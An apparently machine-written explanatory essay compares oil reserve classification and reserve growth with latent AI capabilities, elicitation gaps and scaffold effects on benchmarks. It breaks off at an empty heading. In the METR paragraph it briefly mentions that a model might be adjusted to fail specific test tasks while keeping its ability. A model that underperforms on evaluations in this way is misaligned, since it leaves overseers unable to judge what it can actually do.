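# Latent AI capabilities compared with unrecovered oil reserves

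## What are reserves, and what is a latent capability?

Oil reserves are the part of the oil in known deposits that companies expect to extract and sell under present technical, economic and legal conditions. They are smaller than the total amount of oil underground, and estimates of them change with prices, equipment and knowledge of the rock. An AI model's test score similarly depends partly on the model and partly on the instructions, tools and computing power that testers supply, so the same model may later do things that its first tests did not show. Researchers call an ability latent if the model's training already supports it but ordinary use or testing does not bring it out. Latent capabilities can be compared to oil in a known field that companies have not yet extracted, although the petroleum terms are older and more exact.

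### How geologists classify what is in the ground

The modern scheme began with minerals in general. In 1972 Vincent McKelvey, director of the US Geological Survey, published an article in *American Scientist* that sorted deposits by how certain it is that the material exists and how feasible it is to extract at a profit. The Bureau of Land Management's *Classification of Mineral Reserves and Resources* soon recommended the system. The resulting diagram, which the American Geosciences Institute calls the "McKelvey box", has certainty along one side and feasibility along the other, with reserves in the corner where both are high.

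The U.S. Bureau of Mines and U.S. Geological Survey's *Principles of a Resource/Reserve Classification for Minerals* (1980) defines reserves as what someone could economically extract "at the time of determination". It describes the physical facts of a deposit, such as its grade, thickness and depth, as a relatively unchanging foundation, but the economic boundary moves with costs and markets. A reserve figure therefore has no clear meaning without a date, and the document requires every estimate to carry both a date and an author.

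The amount of copper that counts as reserves depends on its price. Pratt and Brobst (1974), in *Mineral Resources*, reported US Bureau of Mines estimates that domestic copper reserves were 83 million tons at 50 cents a pound, 114 million at 75 cents and 180 million at two dollars. Copper then sold for 65 to 70 cents, so on a strict reading only about 100 to 110 million tons counted as reserves. The other 70 to 80 million tons lay in known deposits that were too deep or too poor to mine at that price. But Pratt and Brobst warned that turning potential resources into reserves "is not a simple matter of raising the price", because much of the material not counted as reserves would first need years of research.

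The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018) is commonly used internationally for oil and gas. It keeps two axes but arranges them differently. The vertical axis is the chance of commerciality, meaning the chance that a company will commit to a project and bring it into production. The horizontal axis is the range of uncertainty about how much oil the project will yield. Doubt about whether the oil exists is now part of the vertical axis. Where nobody has drilled, the chance of commerciality is the chance of a discovery multiplied by the chance of development after a discovery. If those are 30 and 50 percent, the chance of commerciality is 15 percent.

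Evaluators using this system classify projects, such as a set of wells, and give the oil the same class as the project that would extract it.

### One field, several classes

Geologists estimate that the field held 1,000 million barrels before production began. This in-place volume includes oil that may never be extractable. The operator has approved and funded a first set of wells, which should bring up 300 million barrels at today's price. The recovery factor, the share of the in-place volume that given methods can extract at an acceptable cost, is therefore 30 percent. The 300 million barrels are reserves because they meet all four of the Society of Petroleum Engineers' conditions: they are discovered, recoverable, commercial and still in the ground on the date of the estimate.

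Nobody can know exactly how many barrels the wells will yield, so the engineers give three estimates, say 220, 300 and 390 million.

- The low figure is the proved reserves, or 1P. There should be at least a 90 percent chance that recovery will reach or exceed it.
- The middle figure is proved plus probable reserves, or 2P, with a chance of at least 50 percent. Evaluators normally apply the test of commerciality to this one.
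- The high figure, 3P, adds the possible reserves. The chance of recovering that much need only be 10 percent.

The figures are cumulative, so the probable reserves are the 80 million barrels between 220 and 300 million, and the possible reserves are the next 90 million.

A second project, with extra wells between the existing ones, would recover another 100 million barrels, or 10 percent of the in-place volume, but it would lose money at today's price. Those barrels are contingent resources, meaning oil in a known deposit that a project could recover if not for some obstacle. The obstacle here is the price, but in other fields it may be a missing market or a technology still under development. The remaining 600 million barrels count as unrecoverable because no project defined so far would recover them. Some may become recoverable later, and the rest may never be, because of the physics and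 chemistry of the rock.

Geologists also suspect that a separate pool lies under a nearby ridge, where no one has drilled. Any oil that a future project might extract from it is a prospective resource. This oil is not counted in the 1,000 million barrels, which cover only the known field.

Now the price of oil rises far enough for the second project to pay, and the company approves it.

| Best estimates, million barrels | Before | After the price rise and approval |
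|---|---|---|
| In-place volume | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reserves (2P) | 300 | 400 |
| Contingent resources | 100 | 0 |
| Unrecoverable | 600 | 600 |
| Recovery factor | 30% | 40% |

Reserves have grown by a third, although nothing has changed underground and the engineers have learned nothing new about the rock. Under the Society of Petroleum Engineers' rules, moving oil from contingent resources to reserves should not change the estimate of technically recoverable oil unless there is new technical information. If the price falls again and the company is likely to drop the project, the 100 million barrels become contingent resources again.

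The approval matters as much as the price, because the company can book the barrels as reserves only if it shows a firm intention to proceed. It needs evidence of a feasible plan, probable financing, a market, transport and legal permission, and it should normally start work within five years. It cannot book the safest half of the second project as reserves and leave the other half contingent, because a project can have only one class at a time. If the recovery method has no commercial track record, a pilot scheme or an installed part of the project must also have raised production in the same reservoir before the company can book the barrels as reserves.

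Production also lowers reserves. If the field yields 50 million barrels, its reserves fall from 400 million to 350 million, but its estimated total yield remains 400 million. Estimates for known fields tend to rise as companies work them, which is called reserve growth. Studies of reserve growth use the estimated total yield so that past production does not hide the rise.

### How a model comes to have a score

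The AI models discussed here are very large networks of connections. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, which is set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research for policymakers, divides training into two stages. In the first, pre-training, developers run the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that contains broad information but is unrefined.

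Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which continues the training on chosen examples, such as a large body of radiological images. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and give the reward.

Both stages change the weights, but using the finished model, which engineers call inference, ordinarily does not. A great deal can still vary at that point. Developers surround the model with software, called the scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, a memory and a procedure for working through a task. They also set an inference budget, which limits the time, money, steps or tokens the model may use on one attempt. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The budget matters most for reasoning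 systems, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more pre-training, but improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power used during inference.

An evaluation is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The score depends on the weights, scaffold, instructions and budget together, although people usually quote it as a property of the model. Elicitation is the effort to get the model's best performance on the tasks by improving the scaffold, instructions and budget, and sometimes by light fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would produce.

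Suppose a choir treasurer pastes sixty expense claims into a chatbot and asks for the total. The model answers immediately and gets it wrong. The treasurer then turns on a tool that lets the model run small programs, and adds an instruction to check the sum. With the same weights, the model now gets the total right. If a tester tried fifty such lists and the model got twenty right in the plain setting and forty-five with the tool and the instruction, its score would rise from 40 to 90 percent. The plain test would have had an elicitation gap of at least 50 percentage points. The gap could be larger because a still better setup might get all fifty right, and no one can observe the best possible setup directly.

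Gaps this large also occur in real models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 result for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs. The model solved 33 percent of the tasks with little elicitation effort and 62.2 percent with a lot. One model's result on one test doesn't establish the typical size of the gap, but it shows why evaluators often treat a measured score as a lower bound.

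METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed that testers try hard enough to measure what a model could do with a plausible amount of enhancement after training. Its reasons were practical. Someone might steal the model and fine-tune it. A large number of users will try many prompts that no tester thought of. The developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test's specific tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

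METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could repair them. "Spurious" failures have little to do with ability, such as when a bug cuts off the end of the instructions or the model submits an unchecked answer with plenty of its token budget left. METR advises testers to repair these failures, or even count the run as a success. "Real" failures have no obvious remedy, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. METR advises testers to try to reduce these on a set of practice tasks, then accept any that remain on the final test. It also recognized that a repair for one kind of task can do harm on another. For example, careful checking prevents errors in short tasks but can use up the whole budget in long ones. METR had not yet run a full evaluation by this method and described its advice as reasoned guesses, so the line between spurious and real failures is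 a working rule that has not been tested by experiment.

Failure on a test also doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability altogether. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits a capability already present in the model from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. It points out that both can start from the same score, because a latent capability and an absent one may look identical when only behaviour can be compared. The difference matters because people with few resources might bring out a latent capability with very little data and computing power.

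### Three meanings of "overhang"

Writers on AI often say there is an "overhang" when an improvement is available but nobody has made it yet. They use the word for different things.

"Overhang" sometimes means the elicitation gap. The choir treasurer's model could have added up the claims correctly all along with only a tool and an instruction. The term can also mean the improvement that an existing model could gain from training methods its developers have not yet applied to it. For example, a developer might train the same model with reinforcement learning on thousands of bookkeeping problems until it could reconcile a year's accounts, which no prompt or tool had enabled it to do before. Realising this post-training overhang changes the model's weights. The two meanings overlap when fine-tuning is light, since a short course of training may only bring out what the model could nearly do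 already.

The remaining use of the term concerns people more than models. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how a typical person uses them. The treasurer who pays for a chatbot with a program-running tool but never switches the tool on is an example. OpenAI measured the gap by counting the tokens its models used on reasoning for each user. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Of the active users on OpenAI's plan for large organisations, 19 percent had never used data analysis and 14 percent had never used reasoning.

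These figures describe habits and would look much the same whether the models had a lot of unused ability or hardly any. OpenAI called the measure an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the upper limit of what the tools can do. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) changes the definition again, to the gap between what the systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI sells the product it wants people to use more, and heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* remarked that the warning was also advertising. Only the elicitation gap and the post-training overhang matter directly for estimates of what a model can do.

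### The proposed comparison

In the comparison with oil, the trained model corresponds to the field, and prompts, tools, scaffolds and inference budgets correspond to the wells and pumps. A score obtained with a stated method at a stated cost would then correspond to reserves. Performance that testers expect from a known method, but have not yet shown or cannot yet afford, would correspond to contingent resources, and abilities that they only suspect would correspond to prospective resources. A rise in an old model's scores under new scaffolds would be a kind of reserve growth. Geologists can estimate an oil field's in-place volume in barrels before anyone decides how to extract the oil, but it is unclear what the same quantity would be for a model. It is also unclear where further training belongs, since it may draw out capability the model already has, as a better pump would, or add new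 capability, which would be like adding oil to the field.

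## How much did estimates of oil fields grow, and why?

Reserve growth is a rise in a field's estimated total yield, which *Introduction to Aspects of Reserve Growth* (Schmoker, Dyman and Verma, 2001) calls the field's size. Suppose a field has produced 600 million barrels and has reserves of 400 million, so its size is 1,000 million. Five years later, it has produced another 100 million, and engineers still put its reserves at 400 million. Its estimated size is now 1,100 million, so it has grown by 10 percent even though its reserves are unchanged.

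In *The Nature and Importance of Reserve Growth*, a 2009 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Thompson, Sorrell and Speirs therefore find the term "reserve growth" somewhat misleading. They also attribute most of the rise in the world's proved reserves to this growth. Those reserves were at a record level in the late 2000s, although production had kept rising and discoveries had declined since 1964.

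### How much the estimates rose

Schmoker and Klett, in *Estimating Potential Reserve Growth of Known (Discovered) Fields*, compared estimates from 1981 and 1996 for 186 oil fields outside the United States, each with more than 500 million barrels of recoverable oil. The total rose by 26 percent, or about 160 billion barrels, an average of about 1.5 percent a year. Estimates for 37 large gas fields rose by 21 percent over the same period. Estimates rose for 166 of the 223 oil and gas fields, or about three-quarters. The sample may exaggerate growth somewhat if some fields counted as large only because their estimates had already risen.

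Estimates in other regions grew at very different rates. In *The Reality of Reserve Growth*, Verma (2007) found that over 25 years estimates doubled in West Siberia and rose 4.6-fold in onshore US fields. The table lists these figures and others that Thompson and colleagues collected, along with the average yearly rate each implies.

| Fields | Years | Rise in estimated size | Yearly rate | Source |
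|---|---|---|---|---|
| 186 large oil fields outside the US | 15 | 26% | 1.5% | Schmoker and Klett |
| UK offshore, over 500 million barrels | 27 | about 50% | 1.5% | Thompson and colleagues |
| UK offshore, smaller fields | 27 | 20% | 0.7% | Thompson and colleagues |
| West Siberia, over 1 billion barrels | 19 | 100% | 3.7% | Thompson and colleagues |
| West Siberia, smaller fields | 19 | 19% | 0.9% | Thompson and colleagues |
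| US onshore | 25 | 360% | 6.3% | Verma |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The US figure starts at discovery, when estimates rise fastest, while the 186 fields were of all ages in 1981. US operators also report only proved reserves, which start low. Verma attributes the slow growth in the UK to the high cost of developing North Sea fields, which forced companies to estimate more precisely before investing.

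Large fields tend to grow more than small ones, although some studies found no such link. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of 934 fields in the Gulf of Mexico between 1975 and 2002, in which about half grew, a fifth shrank and the rest hardly changed. The growing fields were on average six times larger than the shrinking ones and held 80 percent of the oil and gas. Most of the growth came from finding new reservoirs inside known fields, which is more likely in a large field. Among 78 fields with only one reservoir, 33 shrank and 18 grew.

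A few unusual fields can also account for much of the total growth. *The enigma of oil and gas field growth* (Attanasi and Root, 1994) divided US fields into a common group and outliers. The outliers held less than 15 percent of the resources but grew proportionately six times as much, so they could have supplied up to half of all growth. Many were large old fields of heavy oil, which is thick and flows poorly, or old gas fields in rock that lets little gas through. Attanasi and Root expected the outliers' future growth to depend heavily on prices.

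### Three causes

Thompson and colleagues sort the causes of growth into geological, technological and definitional. Geological growth occurs when engineers raise their estimate of the in-place volume. Technological growth comes from a higher recovery factor. Definitional growth changes neither, and comes from how people classify and report the oil. The same division could be tried on rising AI test scores.

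The Wilmington field in Los Angeles, discovered in 1932, is a good example of geological growth, and *Growth History of Oil Reserves in Major California Oil Fields* (Tennyson, 2005) traces its history. In 1954 a seismic survey, which maps rock layers by their echoes, showed that the structure holding the oil continued for several miles under the sea. Development there had to wait because rapid pumping had made the ground above the field sink by about 30 feet in the 1940s. By 1960 operators had shown that injecting water stopped the sinking, and the offshore expansion began in 1965. The field's estimated size rose from 1.16 billion barrels in 1963, counting only the part already developed, to nearly 3 billion in 1966. The offshore oil accounted for 1.0 to 1.2 billion of that.

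The injected water also pushed more oil towards the wells, so technology accounted for part of the rise in Wilmington's estimate. Engineers expected the water to add 500 to 700 million barrels onshore, but Tennyson estimated that it added about 300 million.

Technology had a much larger effect at Kern River, also in California. Drillers found the field in 1899, but its oil is heavy and the pressure underground is very low. *Kern River Steam Flood Doubles Oil Production* (Jones, McWilliams and Sturm, 1995) reports that the field had produced about 400 million barrels by 1966, or 10 percent of the oil in place. By then, operators were starting to inject steam, which heats the oil until it is thin enough to flow. *Kern River Field* (Swartz, Knauer and colleagues) reports that output rose from 19,000 barrels a day in the late 1960s to over 142,000 by the mid-1980s.

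Coburn (1993) estimated in *Kern River Field* that the field held 4 billion barrels in place and that 2 billion would be recovered in total. The field reached that total in 2007 and was still producing over 80,000 barrels a day. Its recovery factor had passed 50 percent on Coburn's in-place figure. Swartz and colleagues give the in-place volume only as "over 3.5 billion", so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the recovery factor's rise from 10 percent is far larger than that uncertainty.

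At South Belridge, another old Californian field, operators knew of oil in a layer of diatomite, a soft rock made largely of microscopic shells, long before they could produce it at a profit. In the 1970s they learned how to fracture the rock to let the oil out. A new owner began to develop the layer intensively after 1979, and the field's estimated size rose from about 400 million barrels to 1.1 billion by 1990. During the 1990s, operators injected more steam and water and drilled more wells, which raised the estimate to 1.9 billion.

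Such methods account for most of the recent growth in California. Tennyson's *Recent and Potential Growth of Known Recoverable Oil in California, U.S.A* puts the state's total recoverable oil, including past production, at 23.8 billion barrels in 1980 and 30.7 billion in 2004. Heating heavy oil in the San Joaquin Basin, which includes the Kern River field, added over 4 billion barrels of that increase.

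Higher oil prices do not explain the biggest Californian gains, although they can make an expensive method worth using. Tennyson points out that large increases at Kern River, Wilmington and elsewhere came before the price rises of the 1970s, and that growth continued when prices weakened in the late 1980s and 1990s. Prices did matter to individual operators. In 1986, Santa Fe Energy Resources stopped injecting high-quality steam into its part of Kern River because of very low prices and falling output.

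Definitional growth can happen without any new rock or new method. If a regulator lets a company count only the oil close to its existing wells, reported reserves will rise only as the company drills, even if its engineers are confident that the reservoir extends much further. A country can also change its classification system, as Russia did in the 1990s, or a database can add fields that it had left out. Thompson and colleagues also count price effects as definitional growth, since every definition of reserves requires extraction to be profitable. In 2022 the world's proved reserves rose from 1,735 to 1,757 billion barrels, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Global oil and gas reserves increase in 2022* (2022) attributed part of the rise to higher prices.

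A company may also hold several estimates at once. Lawrence Drew, a resource analyst whom Thompson and colleagues quote, wrote that oil companies keep an optimistic set of figures for shareholders, a cautious one for banks and one in between for their own engineers. Published reserves may therefore grow even when the company's expectation has not changed.

Nobody knows how much each cause contributes worldwide, and one region's mix is a poor guide to another's. In the Gulf of Mexico, growth came mainly from new reservoirs, while in California's giant old fields it came mainly from better recovery.

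### How a growth function works

Forecasters seldom have the data to model each of these causes, so they commonly use a field's age as a proxy for the drilling, water injection and improved equipment it tends to receive over the years. A growth function gives the expected size of a field at each age as a multiple of its first estimate.

Attanasi, Mast and Root described the method in 1999. Forecasters need estimates of the size of many fields, repeated every year for a decade or so. They group the fields by year of discovery, then work out how much the estimates change with each year of age. To find the growth from age 19 to age 20, they take all the fields that passed from 19 to 20 during the study and compare their combined size at the two ages:

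growth factor for age 19 = total size at age 20 ÷ total size of the same fields at age 19

If the estimates for those fields add up to 2,000 million barrels at age 19 and 2,030 million a year later, the factor is 1.015. Multiplying the factors for all ages from 0 to *n* − 1 gives the cumulative function, *G*(*n*). To forecast a field's size 30 years from now, the forecaster multiplies its present estimate by *G*(*a* + 30) ÷ *G*(*a*), where *a* is the field's present age.

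In an invented example, *G* is 3.0 at age 10, 4.2 at age 40 and 4.6 at age 70. An estimate of 200 million barrels for a ten-year-old field should grow to 280 million by age 40, because 4.2 divided by 3.0 is 1.4. The same estimate for a forty-year-old field should grow to only about 219 million by age 70.

Schmoker and Klett give two reasons why growth slows like this. Operators gradually use up the methods that could raise recovery. The estimate also becomes more certain as oil comes out of the ground, until the operator abandons the field and its total yield is known. In the function they used, growth is rapid but hard to predict in a field's first few years, and fairly slow by about age 15.

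The curve combines fields from very different periods. Attanasi and colleagues used annual estimates from 1977 to 1991 for fields discovered as early as 1901, so growth from age 4 to 5 was measured on different fields than growth from age 60 to 61. Applying the curve to a young field assumes that in sixty years its estimates will grow as those for early twentieth-century fields did in the 1980s. Attanasi and colleagues acknowledged that it also assumes the same rate of technical progress and the same economic conditions as in the sample years. A growth function for AI models would need similar repeated estimates and would face the same problem of changing methods.

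Old fields do not always follow the curve either. The US function assumed that older fields never grow faster than younger ones and that growth ends at age 90. Tennyson examined 52 Californian fields of more than 100 million barrels. About three-quarters stopped growing significantly within 20 to 30 years of discovery, but 12 kept growing long afterwards. Five of these 12 are in the San Joaquin Basin and date from 1919 or earlier. Estimates for those five rose by factors of 1.8 to 17 between 1950 and 1995. Verma notes that a new recovery method can start a second or even a third round of growth after many years. The US Geological Survey was therefore trying to replace age with the percentage of a field's oil already produced.

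The choice of function can also change the forecast a great deal. Thompson and colleagues describe a 2003 exercise that applied eight functions to the same 1996 data on US fields and produced widely different results. One function had no growth after a field reached age 50.

### What happened to the forecasts

Attanasi and colleagues checked a US forecast against actual growth from 1992 to 1996. Oil estimates grew 33 percent less than projected, while gas estimates grew about 25 percent more. Oil prices were well below their 1991 level during those years and gas prices were mostly above theirs, which probably explains at least part of the difference. The regional forecasts were less reliable than the national ones. For example, oil growth exceeded the projection by 0.7 billion barrels on the Gulf Coast but fell short by 1.2 billion in West Texas and eastern New Mexico.

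The Geological Survey's world forecast, published in 2000, was more ambitious. Data from outside the United States were too patchy to build a world growth function, so Schmoker and Klett applied an American one to more than 13,000 oil and gas fields elsewhere. They considered this better than leaving out reserve growth. The function projected that the estimated oil in these fields would grow by 612 billion barrels over 30 years, from 1,398 to 2,010 billion.

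They set the lowest possible growth at zero and the most likely at 612 billion barrels, and assumed that the uncertainty was the same on both sides, which gave a 90 percent range of 192 to 1,031 billion. They also listed reasons why an American curve might be wrong for other countries. Fields abroad might have more growth left because companies had developed them less intensively, or less growth left because their first estimates were more generous. The minimum of zero ruled out a worldwide fall, an assumption that Thompson and colleagues thought questionable for 2P estimates.

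In the first eight years of the forecast, reserves grew about as fast as the Survey had predicted. *An Evaluation of the USGS World Petroleum Assessment 2000* (Klett, Gautier and Ahlbrandt, 2007) reports 171 billion barrels of growth between 1996 and 2003, which was 28 percent of the forecast in 27 percent of the time. New discoveries added only 69 billion barrels, or 11 percent of the Survey's estimate for them. Even Strahan, who expected world oil production to peak early, accepted in *In praise of the United States Geological Survey* (2007) that the reserve growth forecast was on track.

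But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly half of the growth, 83 billion barrels, was in the Middle East and North Africa, where reserve figures are especially hard to check. Thompson and colleagues cite an industry study that found 465 billion barrels of apparent growth worldwide over roughly the same years, but attributed only 175 billion to ordinary reserve growth and the rest to new and revised data. In their own check, they found that estimates for fields outside the United States grew by another 13.9 percent between 2000 and 2007, with more than half of the world's growth in Saudi Arabia and Iran. They concluded that the forecast deserved some confidence in the short term, but that its errors might have cancelled out.

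In the next forecast, *Assessment of potential additions to conventional oil and gas resources*, Klett, Cook and colleagues (2012) used a different method and estimated 665 billion barrels of oil growth outside the United States. Klett, Cook and colleagues (2015) explain in *U.S. Geological Survey assessment of reserve growth outside of the United States* that the Survey first studied the geology and engineering of individual large American accumulations, then used them as models for large accumulations abroad. The forecast covered only fields with in-place volumes of at least 500 million barrels of oil or the equivalent in gas. The 665 billion is therefore a separate estimate, and the 53 billion barrels by which it exceeds the earlier 612 billion do not measure growth between the two forecasts.

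### Is it mostly cautious reporting?

US companies report proved reserves under rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. According to Thompson and colleagues, these rules were particularly conservative and limited proved reserves to oil in contact with a well. A properly calculated proved (1P) estimate should also be too low nine times out of ten. Such figures would therefore be expected to rise as companies drilled more wells. The petroleum geologist Jean Laherrère argued in 1999 that this caution was the main source of the observed growth, while others attributed more of it to technology.

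If Laherrère was right, applying an American growth function to the rest of the world was a serious mistake. The foreign data were mostly 2P estimates, which already include the probable oil, so the function would add that oil a second time.

Thompson and colleagues replied that 2P estimates grow as well. A fair 2P estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, so it should be revised down about as often as up. Yet none of the estimates for large UK fields in their data fell over 27 years, and on average they rose by about 50 percent. The 2P estimates for the 186 large fields outside the United States also grew, and faster than an American function based on 1P data predicted. Klett (2005), in *United States geological survey's reserve-growth models and their implementation*, later found that an American model closely matched the growth of the same 186 fields, both inside and outside OPEC,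 the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries.

This reply is strongest where outsiders can check the figures, as in the UK. But estimates for many of the smaller UK fields discovered since 1980 shrank, and the government later stopped publishing the series, partly because operators reported inconsistently. The result for the 186 fields depends partly on Middle Eastern estimates that few outsiders have audited. Laherrère, Hall and Bentley (2022), in *How much oil remains for the world to produce*, still consider public 1P figures very misleading and prefer 2P data, but they would reduce some of the 2P estimates too.

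At Kern River, operators actually produced the extra oil, and output rose more than sevenfold once they used steam, so cautious reporting cannot explain that field's growth. It probably does explain some of the gap between the 4.6-fold growth in estimates for onshore US fields and the much slower growth in the North Sea. Estimates that start from a middle figure rather than a cautious one still tend to rise, but more slowly and with more exceptions.

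### When estimates fell or were too high

Better first estimates leave less room for growth. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of gas fields in the Gulf of Mexico that found estimates grew more slowly after 1987, when companies began using three-dimensional seismic surveys more widely. Strahan reports that a consultant observed that in the Gulf's deep water, companies' first estimates over the previous decade had generally proved accurate or too optimistic.

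Some of California's offshore fields were similarly disappointing. Estimates for three of the six giants discovered there between 1966 and 1981 had shrunk by the time of Tennyson's study. At Point Arguello the oil lay in fractured rock, where it flowed easily in some places and hardly at all in others, and production fell faster than the operator had expected. Tennyson suggests that companies had made detailed but overconfident projections before they developed these offshore fields. By contrast, they had made few early attempts to estimate the total yield of the old onshore fields.

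In 2014, the US Energy Information Administration made a much larger cut, lowering its estimate of recoverable oil in California's Monterey shale by about 96 percent, from 13.7 billion barrels to 0.6 billion. The estimate covered oil that companies might recover from largely undeveloped rock, not reserves, and was based on little production data.

Proved reserves can fall sharply too. In 2004 Royal Dutch Shell removed about a fifth of its oil and gas from that category. Its share price dropped immediately and several senior executives resigned. Thompson and colleagues treat this as a definitional change, since the oil was still in the ground.

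Reserves that a government overstates may never be corrected in this way. During the 1980s, several OPEC members raised their declared reserves steeply without reporting comparable discoveries. Critics suspected that they wanted larger production quotas, which depended partly on reserves. Thompson and colleagues note that for some Middle Eastern producers, public estimates of 1P reserves are higher than industry estimates of 2P reserves. The two cannot both be right, because 2P includes everything in 1P. Laherrère and colleagues would cut about 300 billion barrels from the 2P figures for OPEC's Middle Eastern members, which is nearly twice the growth that Klett and colleagues counted for the world outside the United States between 1996 and 2003.

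## How much do tools, prompts and scaffolds add to the same model?

Geologists can add up reserve growth across fields because they measure it all in barrels. AI tests have no common unit, so a gain of ten percentage points on a set of mathematics problems may be a larger or smaller improvement than the same gain on a history quiz. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed training compute as the unit, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

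They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its first training and sorted them into five kinds:

- Tools, such as a calculator or a web browser.
- Prompting, which changes the text the model receives, for example by adding solved examples.
- Other scaffolding, such as programs that pass information between copies of the model.
- Solution choice, in which the model produces many answers and some rule or second model picks one.
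- Data, meaning better examples for fine-tuning.

The last kind always changes the model's weights. Some of the others do too, because a model may need fine-tuning before it can use a tool well.

### Measuring a gain in training compute

Davidson and colleagues call their measure the compute-equivalent gain. It takes four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, without the enhancement.
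2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that developers would need to reach the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Suppose a model scores 40 percent on a test without a calculator and 60 percent with one. If a model without a calculator needs five times as much training compute to score 60 percent, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5. One could describe the steam at Kern River in the same way. Recovery rose about fivefold, so the old methods would have needed a field five times as large to produce as much oil.

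Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. In one case, developers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, and Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10²². The ratio is 20.7, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

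On general question answering, Toolformer beat a different model that had used about seven times as much compute. On translation it showed no significant improvement, even with a translation tool, so the gain there was 1, equivalent to no extra compute. The gains from other enhancements varied as much between tests, and their costs also differed.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
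|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; 1 on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests; about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on several tests; less on others | none | up to 10 times |
| An agent that tries, tests and revises many solutions | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
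| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on mathematics word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on human demonstrations and ratings | over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5 on at least one test, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure but thought the figures were informative taken together.

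Some of their doubts concern the models being compared. Toolformer and GPT-3 had different designs and training data, so the tools may not account for the whole difference in performance. The figure for step-by-step reasoning came from a family of Google models whose largest member had been trained on too little data for its size. A large model trained on enough data would have scored higher, which would have made the gain look smaller. Davidson and colleagues did find smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with newer models.

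The measure is also unreliable when extra training compute hardly improves performance. GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic for its size, so a calculator could easily look like a huge saving in compute. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics test, extrapolating the trend in scores gave a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. The gain of 3,900 for following instructions was based on human judges preferring the trained model's answers, but developers had trained the model specifically to please human judges.

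Researchers cannot calculate a figure for many agents. A language model without tools cannot synthesise a chemical or play Minecraft however long its developers train it, so there is no *C′* to divide by. More recent studies therefore usually keep the model fixed, change the scaffold and compare the scores directly.

### Where the same model did much better

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) reported the gap mentioned earlier, between 33 and 62.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified. They got the 33 percent with a deliberately simple scaffold, which gave the model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and limited it to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The 62.2 percent was the best published result for the same model. They point out that the leading scaffolds typically use more computing power or give the model more options. Many also build in knowledge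 of the test, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing test cases and trying again. The 29-point gap therefore combines the effects of better software, more computing power and tailoring to one benchmark, and the tailoring may do little for programmers with other kinds of work.

In mathematics, a procedure for checking and revising produced an even larger improvement. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems a year for school students and requires complete proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model write a solution, review it and improve it. They then prompted the same model to act as an examiner and list every error and gap in the argument. The model revised the proof in response, and the cycle repeated. The procedure accepted a proof only if it passed five checks, and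 the model had no web search, code execution or other aid.

The procedure solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, which tests models on mathematics contests, had scored the same models at 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 percent, even though it let each model choose the best of 32 attempts.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from finding errors, because each revision gave Gemini 2.5 Pro more reasoning tokens as well as a list of mistakes. The model could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens for one answer, and it nearly always used them all on its first draft. In the earliest runs Huang and Yang also gave Gemini hints on two problems, such as a suggestion to use induction, but it later solved both without hints by using more computation. None of the three models solved the sixth problem. Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about where tiles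 could lie, and further rounds of checking did not lead to a correct proof.

A separate test supports the result. MathArena ran Huang and Yang's code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students, which took place after the code was published. The model scored 94.5 percent with the procedure, which would have placed it third among the 434 human contestants, and 57.7 percent without it, which would have placed it 92nd.

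### Three scaffolds on the same questions

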